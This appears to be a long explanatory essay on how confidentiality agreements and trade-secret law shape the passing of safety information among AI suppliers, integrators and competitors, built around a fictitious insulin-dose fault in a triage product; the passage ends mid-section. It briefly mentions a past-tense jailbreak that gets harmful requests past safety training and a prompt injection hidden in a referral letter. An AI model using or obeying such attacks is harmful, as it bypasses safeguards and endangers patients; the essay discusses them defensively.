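# Confidentiality between organisations that build a technology together, and formal channels for passing safety information between them

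## What organisations build together and what they need to tell each other

Organisations that build a technology together share part of what they know and keep the rest confidential. For example, a company that sells a chatbot to banks often rents the language model inside it (the trained program that reads and writes the text) from another company, and neither shows the other all of its engineering. Contracts and trade-secret law support this confidentiality, and both sides usually want it. But some of the confidential knowledge concerns safety. An engineer at the model company may know of a fault that the chatbot company could work around, and the chatbot company may have records of mistakes that only the model company can correct. A channel is an agreed route for passing specified safety-relevant information from one organisation to another, such as a clause in a supply contract or a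 body that collects accident reports from many firms.

### Three relations

A supplier makes a component, such as an AI model, and an integrator builds a product on it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map these and other ties among about 9,700 organisations. IBM, for example, builds OpenAI's models into its consulting platform, and ByteDance accesses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. In an arrangement like ByteDance's, the model's maker and the company using it may have no contract with each other. The map understates the number of ties, since private deals leave no public documents, and it is densest around the 36 model providers where the search began. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), each organisation along such a chain can generally see and control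 only the parts it manages itself.

In joint development, partners work on one thing together, such as a research project run by a university and a drug company. In its *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation*, WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, distinguishes between background, the knowledge each partner brings, and foreground, the knowledge they create together. The project fails unless information flows in both directions, but the partners still limit what they share. They usually sign a confidentiality agreement before they have decided to cooperate, and that first agreement covers only the information they need to decide. The recipient may also prefer to receive less, because every additional secret extends its duty of confidentiality. WIPO also warns of "contamination", in which another firm's secrets get mixed with a company's own and expose it to a lawsuit.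 The recipient's lawyers may therefore not want a safety warning that comes with design details, even if its engineers do.

Competitors may have no contract with each other, but they build the same kind of system and tend to meet the same hazards. Some evidence for this comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their makers and underlying designs differed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that, among 38 models, pairs whose texts had less structure in common gave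 the same wrong answer less often, though the association was modest. Shared errors on exam questions don't measure the chance that two products have a particular fault in common when used in a hospital. Still, a company that finds a fault in its own model has some reason to suspect that its rivals' customers have the problem too.

Two companies can have several of these relations at once. OpenAI serves its models partly through Google's cloud, while Google sells models that compete with OpenAI's, and in September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety with Google DeepMind and another rival, Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

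### Trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and safety-relevant information

WIPO describes a trade secret as information that people in the relevant business do not generally know, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. It does not have to be registered. Protection lasts as long as these conditions hold, so a careless disclosure can end it permanently. A competitor may lawfully discover the same information through its own work.

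Knowledge of failures can also qualify as a trade secret. WIPO gives the example of unsuccessful attempts to overcome a medicine's side effects. A competitor that knew of these attempts could avoid repeating them. Such knowledge is usually called negative know-how, and it makes up much of what safety engineers know.

A confidentiality agreement, often called an NDA (non-disclosure agreement), is a contract that limits who may receive information and what they may do with it. It normally states a permitted purpose, such as evaluating a component before buying it. A trade secret shared under such an agreement remains a trade secret because the recipient has promised to guard it, and a company that holds another's secret under licence can be liable if one of its employees leaks it. The agreement can also cover confidential information that does not meet the conditions for a trade secret. Even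 when a process is too widely known to be a trade secret, the fact that a company uses it can be one. In one of WIPO's examples, a manufacturer binds its employees not to reveal that it still uses an outdated process known throughout the industry. Whether a confidentiality agreement can forbid an engineer to report something depends on its clauses and on the statutes that override some of them.

Safety-relevant information is knowledge that would change what another organisation does to prevent harm. For example, if a model company tells a hospital that its model confuses two units of measurement, the hospital could change a form the same day. The company's record of the training runs it abandoned may be a valuable secret but of no use to the hospital.

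### Five kinds of information that may need to cross

Suppliers usually hold the knowledge of failures and limits that integrators and users need. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers know what safety problems came up while they were building a model and how it did in internal tests, but that much of this stays undisclosed. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note that the developer knows how its model fails but not what people will use it for, while users, who know the use and what would follow from an error there, may never hear about the failures. They infer that this is "most likely" due to commercial confidentiality. They also give two other causes that lifting confidentiality would not remove. A company may be unaware that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when the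 components of two companies interact.

Suppliers and integrators need information from each other to work out the conditions for using a component safely. A supplier's safety claims hold in the circumstances in which it tested the component, but may not hold in others. An assumption of use is a condition that the supplier states along with its claims, for example that the model will receive typed English text or that a trained person will check any dose before acting on it. The integrator has to know these assumptions to design within them. But the supplier can hardly write a useful list without some idea of what integrators intend to build, and integrators may also regard their plans as secret.

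The organisation using the product is the first to see incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). The integrator may have them in its logs, but the supplier, usually the only one able to retrain the model, may see nothing. Other users need the reports too. Bengio and colleagues note that when one model underlies many applications, a fault in it can spread to all of them, so a near miss in one hospital may be the only advance warning for the next. They also list fragmented information sharing between developers, deployers and infrastructure providers as one of the things that make AI risks hard to manage.

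No particular party usually holds knowledge of threats and attack methods. A supplier's own testers may find a way round a safeguard, an integrator may notice one in its traffic, or an outside researcher may publish one. Everyone who runs a similar system, including competitors, needs to hear of it, preferably before attackers do. But the information can itself do harm if attackers get it. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, cite research which found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training, and that short description is all anyone needs to try the attack.

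Suppliers of data and models, and the integrators who build on their work, each hold ethical information that the other needs. Suppliers know how their components were made, including whether a dataset is biased, where it came from and on what terms. Widder and Wong (2023), in *Thinking Upstream*, discuss a proposal that software buyers should routinely ask whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it were paid an appropriate wage. A model company may have defensible reasons to say little about its data, such as protecting its intellectual property, but saying little can also conceal the use of unlicensed material. The integrator and its customers know what the finished product will do and to whom. Widder (2023) argues in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that building from standard modules divides ethical knowledge,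 because people can use a module without understanding how it works and can make one without knowing where it will be used.

Military use is a current example. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that officials monitoring the US operation to seize Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, had access to Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's classified cloud and a platform belonging to the software company Palantir. According to a senior US official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied raising any concerns with Palantir, and the company told Fortune (2026)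 that its talks with partners had gone no further than "strictly technical matters". The accounts conflict, so it is unclear who asked what. But Anthropic had terms on how customers could use its model, while Palantir and the military held the facts about a particular use. If the official's version is right, even asking caused Anthropic trouble, since Fortune relays a report that the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and passed it on to the Pentagon.

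### An invented example: a triage product with a dose fault

The companies and the hospital in this example are fictitious. Company A supplies a language model. Company B uses the model to build a triage product that reads referral letters and medication lists and proposes how urgently each patient needs to see a doctor. Hospital C uses the product. Company D sells a rival model.

A's engineers have found that their model misreads some abbreviated doses. It reads "6u" of insulin (six units) as 60 units. ISMP (2024), a US institute for medication safety, has "U" for units on its list of error-prone abbreviations because people mistake it for a zero or a 4, and the patient can get ten times the dose or more. ISMP Canada describes a patient who received 60 units of insulin after someone misread "6u". Other abbreviations are ambiguous even when clearly printed. "MR" can mean mitral regurgitation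 (a leaking heart valve) or a modified-release drug. According to *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, between 9 and 12% of physicians in Malaysia had made a wrong diagnosis and given the wrong therapy because they misinterpreted an abbreviation. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* lists abbreviation and terminology errors as one of five categories of clinically relevant error in notes that a language model had rewritten.

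A could demonstrate the fault to B by handing over its test set, but it reasonably declines to. The test items are variations on A's training exercises, sorted by the stage of training at which the fault appeared, so a competent reader could work out from them what data A uses and in what order. A has also tried two repairs that failed. Knowledge of those failures is negative know-how, and it would save D months.

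B has logs of near misses. On several nights, nurses at C noticed that the product had proposed an impossible dose and corrected it, and no patient was harmed. From the logs, A could learn how often the fault occurs on real wards and with which abbreviations, which it cannot learn from its test set. But the logs also contain patient records and the instructions B wrote to steer the model, which are most of what B has to sell. A never sees the logs. B files the corrections as ordinary user edits because nobody has told it that the model has a fault.

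D's model has the same fault, and A does not know this. If C bought a product built on D's model instead, C's patients would be no safer. D is free to find the fault through its own testing, but discussing product defects with A could raise questions under antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition.

| Kind of information | In the triage case | Who holds it | Who needs it |
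|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures and limits | The model reads "6u" as 60 | A | B and C; D, to check its own model |
| Conditions of safe use | Doses must reach the model with the units written out | A knows what it tested, C knows how its wards write doses | B, which designs the input |
| Incidents and near misses | Nurses' corrections on the night shift | C and B | A, and other hospitals whose products use A's model |
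| Threats and attack methods | A hidden instruction in a referral letter moves the patient up the queue | B, which caught one | A, D and other integrators |
| Ethical facts | A trained on patient records of uncertain consent; B plans to sell triage scores to insurers | A for the records, B for the plan | B and C for the records, A and C for the plan |

B could protect C's patients if A told it only to write out the units before the text reaches the model. That would disclose almost nothing about how A trains, though D's salespeople might find it useful. But B has reason to want more. Without an error rate or some sample cases, it cannot judge whether to change an input form or withdraw the product for a week, and it has only A's word that the remedy works. Any detail A adds to settle those doubts brings it closer to revealing the test set.

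## How confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law restrain engineers

Three sets of rules apply when an engineer at Company A wants to phone Company B and say that the model reads "6u" as 60. The engineer's employment contract forbids disclosing A's confidential information without permission. The confidentiality agreement between A and B governs what B may do with the information. Trade-secret law applies to both companies and to people who have signed nothing, such as an engineer at D who gets the information third-hand.

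A confidentiality agreement between two companies restricts what each may do with information it receives from the other, so company A remains free to tell company B anything that belongs to A alone. The agreement still restrains A's engineer indirectly, because someone at A has to authorise the disclosure and will want to know whether the agreement would protect the information once B had it.

### A typical agreement, clause by clause

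Suppose A and B signed a mutual confidentiality agreement two years ago, while B was choosing a model, and have not changed it since. The agreement and the companies are fictitious, but the clauses are typical.

An agreement may define confidential information broadly, as everything non-public that either company tells the other. The engineer's warning then becomes confidential as soon as B hears it, even if the engineer would be glad for B to repeat it to every hospital. A narrow definition covers only documents marked confidential and spoken information that the speaker confirms in writing within a set period, such as 30 days. If the engineer describes the test set on the phone and nobody at A sends the confirmation, B has no contractual duty to keep the description secret. A narrow definition therefore gives a company good reason to stop its engineers from talking to the other company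 by phone.

The permitted purpose is to evaluate A's model for a possible licence. B finished that evaluation long ago and now runs a product in a hospital, so the clause, read strictly, does not let B use A's error rates to redesign an input form. A wider purpose, such as evaluating and integrating the model, would allow the redesign but might not let B use the same figures to decide whether to switch to D's model. The clause also limits A. If B gave A its logs so that A could support B's product, A could look for the cause of the wrong doses, but could not necessarily use the logs to retrain a model that it sells to everyone, even though patients in other hospitals need that retraining.

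Need-to-know limits allow B to show A's information only to staff who need it for the permitted purpose. That includes the two engineers who maintain B's connection to the model, but probably not the support staff who file the nurses' corrections, although they are the most likely to recognise the fault in their records. Companies apply similar limits internally. Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021), in *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, write that companies often treat their AI systems as trade secrets and reveal assumptions and limitations only to regulators, or to customers with specific compliance needs. They add that access rights can leave most development groups with a narrow picture of the model. Under such limits, the engineer at A who talks to B every week may never have heard of the dose fault.

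The exclusions let the recipient use information that is public, that it already had, that it received from someone entitled to share it, or that it developed independently. If B had worked out from the nurses' corrections that the model misreads "6u", that knowledge would be B's own and this agreement would not stop B from telling C. But B filed the corrections as ordinary user edits. If A's warning comes first, B will struggle to show that it would have found the fault without A, so the warning could leave B less free to speak. A careful lawyer at B might ask the engineers to write down and date everything they know about dose errors before they take A's call.

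Some agreements have a residual-knowledge clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever they retain in unaided memory. B's engineers could then apply what they remember of A's warning to another product, even one built on D's model. Suppliers dislike the clause. It affects short warnings most, because staff can remember that "6u" becomes 60 but can't memorise a test set. Without the clause, having relied on memory is a poor defence. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets if they meet the ordinary definition, though the instruction treats personal skills separately.

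If a court or regulator orders B to produce information, the compelled-disclosure clause lets B hand over only what the order requires, usually after telling A so that A can object. For example, B could give a health regulator its records of wrong doses if the regulator demanded them. The clause does not cover reports B makes to the regulator on its own initiative, though statutes protect some of these regardless of the contract.

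The agreement covers information that the companies exchange during its first two years, and the confidentiality duties last for five years after that, or longer for trade secrets. If the two years have already ended, the agreement will not cover the engineer's warning to B. If it does cover the warning, A will probably have retired the model by the time B may speak freely about it. When the agreement ends, B must return or destroy A's information, which may include error rates that an accident investigator would later want to see.

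B may pass A's information to subcontractors that accept the same duties, and B is liable for their breaches. A firm that B hires to test the triage product could get the warning this way. C could not, because it is B's customer and does no work for B. Even if A agreed to add C, C would have to accept the same duties and could not then warn the hospital across town. D competes with A, and the agreement does not let B tell D anything it learned from A. If B also builds a product on D's model and sees the same misreading there, it can report to D what it saw. It cannot tell D that A's model has the same fault, how often the fault occurs there or which repairs A has tried.

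The remedies for a breach are damages and, because money rarely restores a lost secret, an injunction, a court order to stop using or disclosing the information. A does not breach the agreement by staying silent about the fault, so someone who reads only this contract will see no penalty for silence. If A does not mention the fault and a patient gets 60 units of insulin, however, A may be liable under other law.

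A can lift any of the limits on its own information by consenting. A two-line email from someone with authority at A would be enough to let B tell its customers to write out the units of every dose. But this agreement doesn't make anyone responsible for writing that email, though the supply contract might.

### What the law counts as a trade secret

A confidentiality agreement binds only the parties to it. Trade-secret law binds outsiders as well, but it protects a narrower range of information.

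The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners sue in US federal courts, uses the definition of a trade secret in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021). Almost any business, scientific, technical or engineering information can qualify if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it meets a second condition. The information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016 this condition referred to what "the public" knew. It now refers to people who could profit from the information, so what D's engineers know matters more than what patients know.

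EU Directive 2016/943, which member states implement through their own laws, sets the same three conditions that WIPO describes. Information counts as secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. A compilation can qualify even when its individual parts are known, so A's test set could be a trade secret although every abbreviation in it appears on public lists.

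Neither law stops other people from discovering the same facts. The US definition of "improper means" excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. The directive allows people to observe, study and test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid duty not to. This greatly affects what A can claim in the triage case.

| What A knows | Could others learn it by testing the model? | Would it help D's engineers? | Trade secret? |
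|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads "6u" as 60 | Yes, in minutes, if they thought to try it | Slightly, as a hint to check their own model | Doubtful |
| How often the model misreads each common abbreviation | Yes, with some weeks of work | Slightly | Arguable |
| The test set, sorted by stage of training | No | Yes | Very likely |
| The two repairs that failed | No | Yes, it would save months | Very likely |

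According to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the US law firm Beck Reed Riden, a leading model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the methods used to train it comfortably meet the US test for a trade secret. It is less clear whether the outputs that a model gives to any paying user can be trade secrets. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that a federal appeals court ordered a new trial between two companies because the jury instructions had wrongly required the defendant to prove that it could have discovered the claimed secrets lawfully. A trade-secret owner in that court's territory should therefore expect to prove that its information was not readily discoverable.

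C mainly needs to know the fault and the error rates, and A's trade-secret claim is weakest for those. If B withholds them from C, it does so mostly because of the contract.

### Reasonable measures and informal talk

A court decides whether an owner took reasonable measures by looking at what it did, such as restricting access, marking documents and having partners sign agreements. Suppose A's engineers regularly discuss failures with friends from other companies after conferences. If one of them describes a secret to someone with no duty to keep it, A may lose protection for that secret. The habit also lets future defendants argue that A did not take reasonable measures to protect its other secrets. If A sues a rival over stolen training data years later, the rival's lawyers will ask for emails about those conversations. A is therefore safer forbidding all such conversations, even about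 faults that were never secret, than trusting each engineer to judge what is harmless.

Everyday habits of storing files have come up in a current lawsuit between Apple and OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers allege that Apple encourages employees to mix work files with their personal iCloud accounts so that it can later accuse those who leave of theft. Apple answers that the case is about deliberate stealing and "not about inadvertent retention", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*.

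A secret shared under a signed agreement normally stays protected. The same two engineers exchanging the same facts therefore put A's secrets at much less risk in a scheduled meeting under an agreement than in a hotel bar. But a warning that would take five minutes to give in the bar may be delayed for weeks until the agreement is signed.

### Negative know-how

A can release a corrected model without explaining what it changed, so everyone can benefit from a working repair that stays secret. But when a repair fails, B often needs the information that A is keeping secret.

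Suppose that, in one of its failed repairs, A instructed the model to expand every abbreviation before reading the dose. This corrected "6u", but it also expanded the "MR" after some drug names to "mitral regurgitation", so the summaries wrongly listed a leaking heart valve for patients taking modified-release tablets. B also writes instructions for the model, and may well try this one first once it hears about "6u". If B knew the result, C's patients would be safer and D would save several weeks.

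The law has long recognised that negative results can be valuable. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly all US states have adopted, gives the example of long and expensive research that proves a process will not work. The federal definition of a trade secret covers all forms of technical information with actual or potential value, though it does not mention failures.

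A could tell B not to instruct the model to expand abbreviations, without disclosing the test data or the reason for the failure. B can act on this at once, but without the reason it cannot tell whether a narrower instruction would be safe, such as one to expand only abbreviations for units.

Rights in negative know-how are also hard to enforce. If A suspects D of using knowledge of A's failed repairs, it has to explain why D's engineers did not try a particular repair. An engineer who moves from A to D cannot forget which repairs failed, and such knowledge is a large part of an engineer's experience. The line between a former employer's secret and an engineer's own skill is therefore least clear for this kind of knowledge.

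### Contamination

WIPO's warning to recipients about contamination has a basis in US statute. Under the United States Code, a company can be liable for using a secret if it knew or had reason to know that the secret came through someone with a duty to protect it. It can also be liable for using a secret that arrived by accident, if it realised this before materially changing its position. D therefore cannot ignore the source of a helpful email.

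Suppose that an engineer at A, worried about patients, emails the test set to D's safety team. D's engineers are already working on dose errors and finish their own repair three months later. D is entitled to the repair if its engineers developed it independently, but it may now have to convince a court that they did not use the email. D's lawyers may therefore lock the email away and keep anyone who read it off the repair team. D then also loses the one part of the email it could probably have used safely, the warning that its own model may misread "6u".

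Contamination is harder to prove or disprove when the product is a trained model. xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that xAI said its former employees had taken. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, if the case had continued, one of the hardest questions would have been how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used the secrets. An innocent company would struggle to prove that it had not, since it cannot open its model and show where each ability came from. The owner of the secrets may then ask to search the recipient's systems. In its dispute with OpenAI, Apple asked for a forensic inspection of all devices and repositories containing its trade secrets, which the judge called a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Apple's lawyer replied that Apple would limit the inspection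 to a small number of employees.

### Lawsuits over trade secrets

The best-known case before the current ones began in February 2017, when Waymo, which had started as Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber. Waymo alleged that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up that Uber then bought. Part of Waymo's evidence came from a supplier that had accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. Uber fired Levandowski that May. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Waymo received a stake in Uber worth about $245 million, and Uber promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

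OpenAI, the company that did the hiring, won the xAI case. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in February 2026 and an amended version on June 15. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. She also found that xAI had not shown that its former engineer Xuechen Li disclosed trade secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot bring the same claims again in her court. OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026).

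Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had sued Li separately, and that the court in that case issued a temporary restraining order after finding that xAI was likely to succeed on its trade-secret claim against him. Li, like Levandowski, was in a weaker position than the company, which is relevant to any engineer thinking of calling a partner without permission.

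Apple and OpenAI have been partners since 2024, when Apple built ChatGPT into its software, but OpenAI is now developing its own devices. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It also accuses two former employees of breaching their intellectual property agreements, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Apple says OpenAI extracted information including testing methods and designs, Claims Journal reports. OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft. In October, after the judge said he was "highly likely" to order OpenAI to stop using the disputed information, the company pledged not to use it. On November 27 OpenAI withdrew its request to dismiss the case and countersued, accusing Apple of stealing its secrets through an employee who had returned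 to Apple. The trial is due in July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

OpenAI's countersuit also alleges that Apple demanded that shared suppliers identify their OpenAI projects and the employees assigned to them. Gulf News reports that, according to the filing, suppliers moved meetings so that Apple would not see them, and one shifted OpenAI's production to the night. Apple calls the filing an attempt to distract from its own lawsuit. If the allegations are true, a supplier that found a defect in a component it makes for both companies would have reason to hesitate before mentioning one customer's product to the other.

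Other cases have not gone to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Palantir AI Workers Blocked From Poaching, Using Secrets* (2026) reports that Palantir won an order barring three former employees, now at the start-up Percepta AI, from recruiting Palantir's staff and using its confidential information. The order let them keep working at Percepta, and in May 2026 the judge sent the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Jain et al*. Scale AI, which labels data for training models, sued its rival Mercor in September 2025. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale accused a former executive of taking more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies about a large customer.

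All of these disputes began when people changed employers, and in most of them the owner of the trade secrets says those people took files with them. None involved an engineer warning a partner about a hazard, so they are weak evidence that such a warning would lead to a lawsuit. They do show how much a company can spend on a dispute even when it wins, and a manager deciding whether to authorise a call to a partner may give that expense more weight than the small chance of losing.

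### Why companies share more with an agreement than without one

Abolishing confidentiality agreements would probably make organisations share less with each other. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the underlying problem, known as Arrow's disclosure paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A seller who expects this will not show it to them.

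Without protection, A would have had to choose between showing B enough to evaluate the model and keeping its methods from B, which might take them to D. A confidentiality agreement lets a company see information without being free to use it. Trade-secret law places similar limits on people who have not signed an agreement. In *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, Lemley (2008) argues that without this protection, companies would put more effort into physical secrecy and share less with employees and partners.

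The paradox also affects safety warnings, because the sample cases B needs to judge the dose fault are part of the test set. A can show B those cases once they have signed an agreement. B may have few other ways to get such details. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists safety practices and testing before release among the matters on which AI developers publish too little. An integrator that wants to know more has to ask its supplier privately, and the supplier will usually want a confidentiality agreement signed first.

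But Arrow's argument covers only information that loses its value to the owner when someone else learns it, such as the test set and the failed repairs. It doesn't cover the fact that the model reads "6u" as 60, which B has no wish to buy and A could share without revealing any technique. Companies have other motives for keeping such facts secret. For example, Chen and colleagues mention the wish to reduce the legal liability that could follow if internal knowledge came out in a lawsuit. A's lawyers might therefore advise against a written warning, however strict a confidentiality agreement B had signed.

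## What interviews and accidents show about why safety information stays inside

Even without a confidentiality agreement between A and B, A's engineer might not phone B about the misread doses. The engineer might assume that B tests its own product, A's managers might not want D to learn where the model is weak, and A's lawyers might not want a record of the call. It matters which of these reasons is strongest, because a better contract would remove only some of them. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from interviews in which engineers describe how they handle safety information, and from accidents after which companies had to open their files.

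### Crash data at autonomous vehicle companies

In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues asked why companies that develop autonomous vehicles rarely share crash and near-crash records beyond what regulators require. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations, mostly vehicle manufacturers and specialised driving-technology companies. Three of the twelve had academic ties.

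All of them saw benefits in sharing. One complained that companies' test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area keep collecting the same data. Yet none reported using safety-critical data from outside to design vehicles. They used public datasets for other things, such as comparing the performance of algorithms.

Earlier research had often named privacy as an obstacle, but the interviewees thought companies could overcome it. Most already blurred the faces of people in the street, and some had adopted stronger techniques. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that privacy may be no more than a distraction or an "excuse". They say much the same about the volume of data, which companies already know how to reduce. The interviewees worried more that crash data reveals how a company designs its vehicles. They described four kinds of knowledge that an outsider could extract from it, and A's test set in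 the triage case would reveal similar things.

| What crash data can reveal | Example from the interviews | Counterpart in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| How the company defines safety | One team searches for people lying on the ground, a sign that a car has hit a cyclist or motorcyclist | Which dose errors A counts as dangerous |
| How its machine learning works | Recordings show how the sensors work, including those on unreleased prototypes | The order of A's training stages |
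| Where its vehicles fail | Engineers collect the images a model got wrong and choose new training data to match | The abbreviations that A's model misreads |
| Who might be liable | Drivers were looking at their phones or breaking the law just before an incident | Whether the nurse or the product should have caught a wrong dose |

The interviewees also regarded this knowledge as their companies' property because it had cost so much to produce. Many said that identifying dangerous situations could take more time and money than fixing them afterwards. One said there was no easy way to look up the twenty scenarios in which a vehicle had performed worst. Another worked for a company that employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label data. Companies also held on to data they had no use for yet, in case it turned out to be valuable.

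"Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage," one interviewee said. Some companies thought they were ahead in labelling, others in simulation or in choosing what the cars should record, and interviewees accepted that no company led in everything. An exchange could therefore benefit all of them, but each would risk giving away more than it got back.

Sandhaus and colleagues infer that a lack of incentives hinders sharing more than a lack of tools does. They suggest separating the safety knowledge that everyone should have from design insights that a company may keep private. Companies could, for example, describe dangerous situations in a shared simulator without handing over recordings or models. One interviewee's company was working on federated learning, which trains a common model without pooling the data. Several interviewees were more willing to share with universities.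 Doing so could improve a company's reputation without helping a competitor much.

None of the barriers in these findings is a confidentiality agreement. This is limited evidence that such agreements don't prevent sharing, because the study asked about sharing with rivals, researchers and the public. A company that owns its crash data usually has no agreement with these groups that would forbid it to share. Interviews about what a sensor supplier may tell a carmaker could produce a different answer. Some interviewees in the study said that stakeholders such as vehicle manufacturers advised them to hold data back, which hints at this possibility.

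The sample is also small. If contracts were the main obstacle at one company in ten, a random sample of twelve companies would include none of them about 28% of the time. The researchers recruited through personal networks rather than at random, because companies' concern for their intellectual property made open recruitment difficult. They warn that the people they reached may be unusually open about proprietary work, and that the interviews reflect a Western viewpoint.

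### Engineers who think someone else is responsible

Competition explains less of the silence between a supplier and its customer, since both want the product to work. Widder and Nafus (2022) studied this relationship in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewing 27 people who build AI, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, about the harm their systems might do. The interviewees readily acknowledged that harm was possible, but usually thought dealing with it was someone else's job, most often in another team or organisation.

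The interviewed engineers expected different people to deal with problems, depending on their own place in the supply chain. One engineer who built general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a buyer then uses to make gun barrels. Another had built a machine-translation demonstration from open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because others had written it, and he expected whoever deployed the translation to deal with any bias. He thought a competent engineer in that field would already know about the problem. A technical lead who worked closer to the users, at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients, described its programme managers as a "buffer". His company was changing its process so that he would no longer have to join conversations with customers.

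The translation engineer's assumption could easily arise in the triage case. A could suppose that any company selling software to hospitals checks doses, and B could suppose that A had tested its model on common abbreviations, without either of them hiding anything.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without understanding them. The engineers treated customers and suppliers much like the insides of other people's modules, as things they did not need to know about. Growth made this worse, and one participant who knew all his current clients and what they did expected to lose track if the number rose to 10,000. Others had no work time set aside for such questions. One team had a contractor write its first model card, a short standard document on a model's performance and limits.

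The engineers cared how their work was used. One wanted to know where his software was used and for what purpose. Another had watched a client's videos of garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night, and feared that the system would report them for taking breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. That stopped the project, but the client could not have learned from the delay what was wrong with it.

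The reasons that Widder and Nafus report do not include confidentiality agreements. However, they asked about possible harms and the guidelines under which engineers should consider them. An engineer who has measured a particular fault, as A's has, would find it harder to say that it is someone else's responsibility. The study is therefore better evidence on ethical information and unknown uses than on known defects.

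Widder and Nafus propose three remedies, which differ in how much of the division of labour they would keep:

- Companies could keep it but say clearly who does which task, and pass a model card along the chain so that each organisation adds what it knows.
- They could strengthen the connections between organisations, with contracts that require such documents and customers who routinely ask for them.
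- They could give up general-purpose modules and build software together with the people it affects. In the example they cite, a team spent 19 months in weekly meetings, and six more in biweekly ones, listening to community health workers in order to create a patient intake form.

Working this closely with users would probably reveal the most, but A could not do it for every hospital that uses its model. The remedies that take less work help only if people can use the information they receive. One participant, a student building software to detect cancer, did not know how the X-ray machine had produced his images. Widder and Nafus doubt that better documentation of the dataset would have helped him.

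### Suppliers and parent companies in safety-critical industries

Makers of cars and medical devices have had more practice, because safety standards require them to analyse hazards, which they can't do without their suppliers and customers. Wang, Graziotin and colleagues (2018), in *Communication channels in safety analysis*, surveyed 39 people and interviewed another 21 at seven companies in these and related industries. One researcher also spent three weeks observing at one of the companies. Of the 60 participants, 48 worked at three of the companies, all Chinese subsidiaries of a German car-parts maker.

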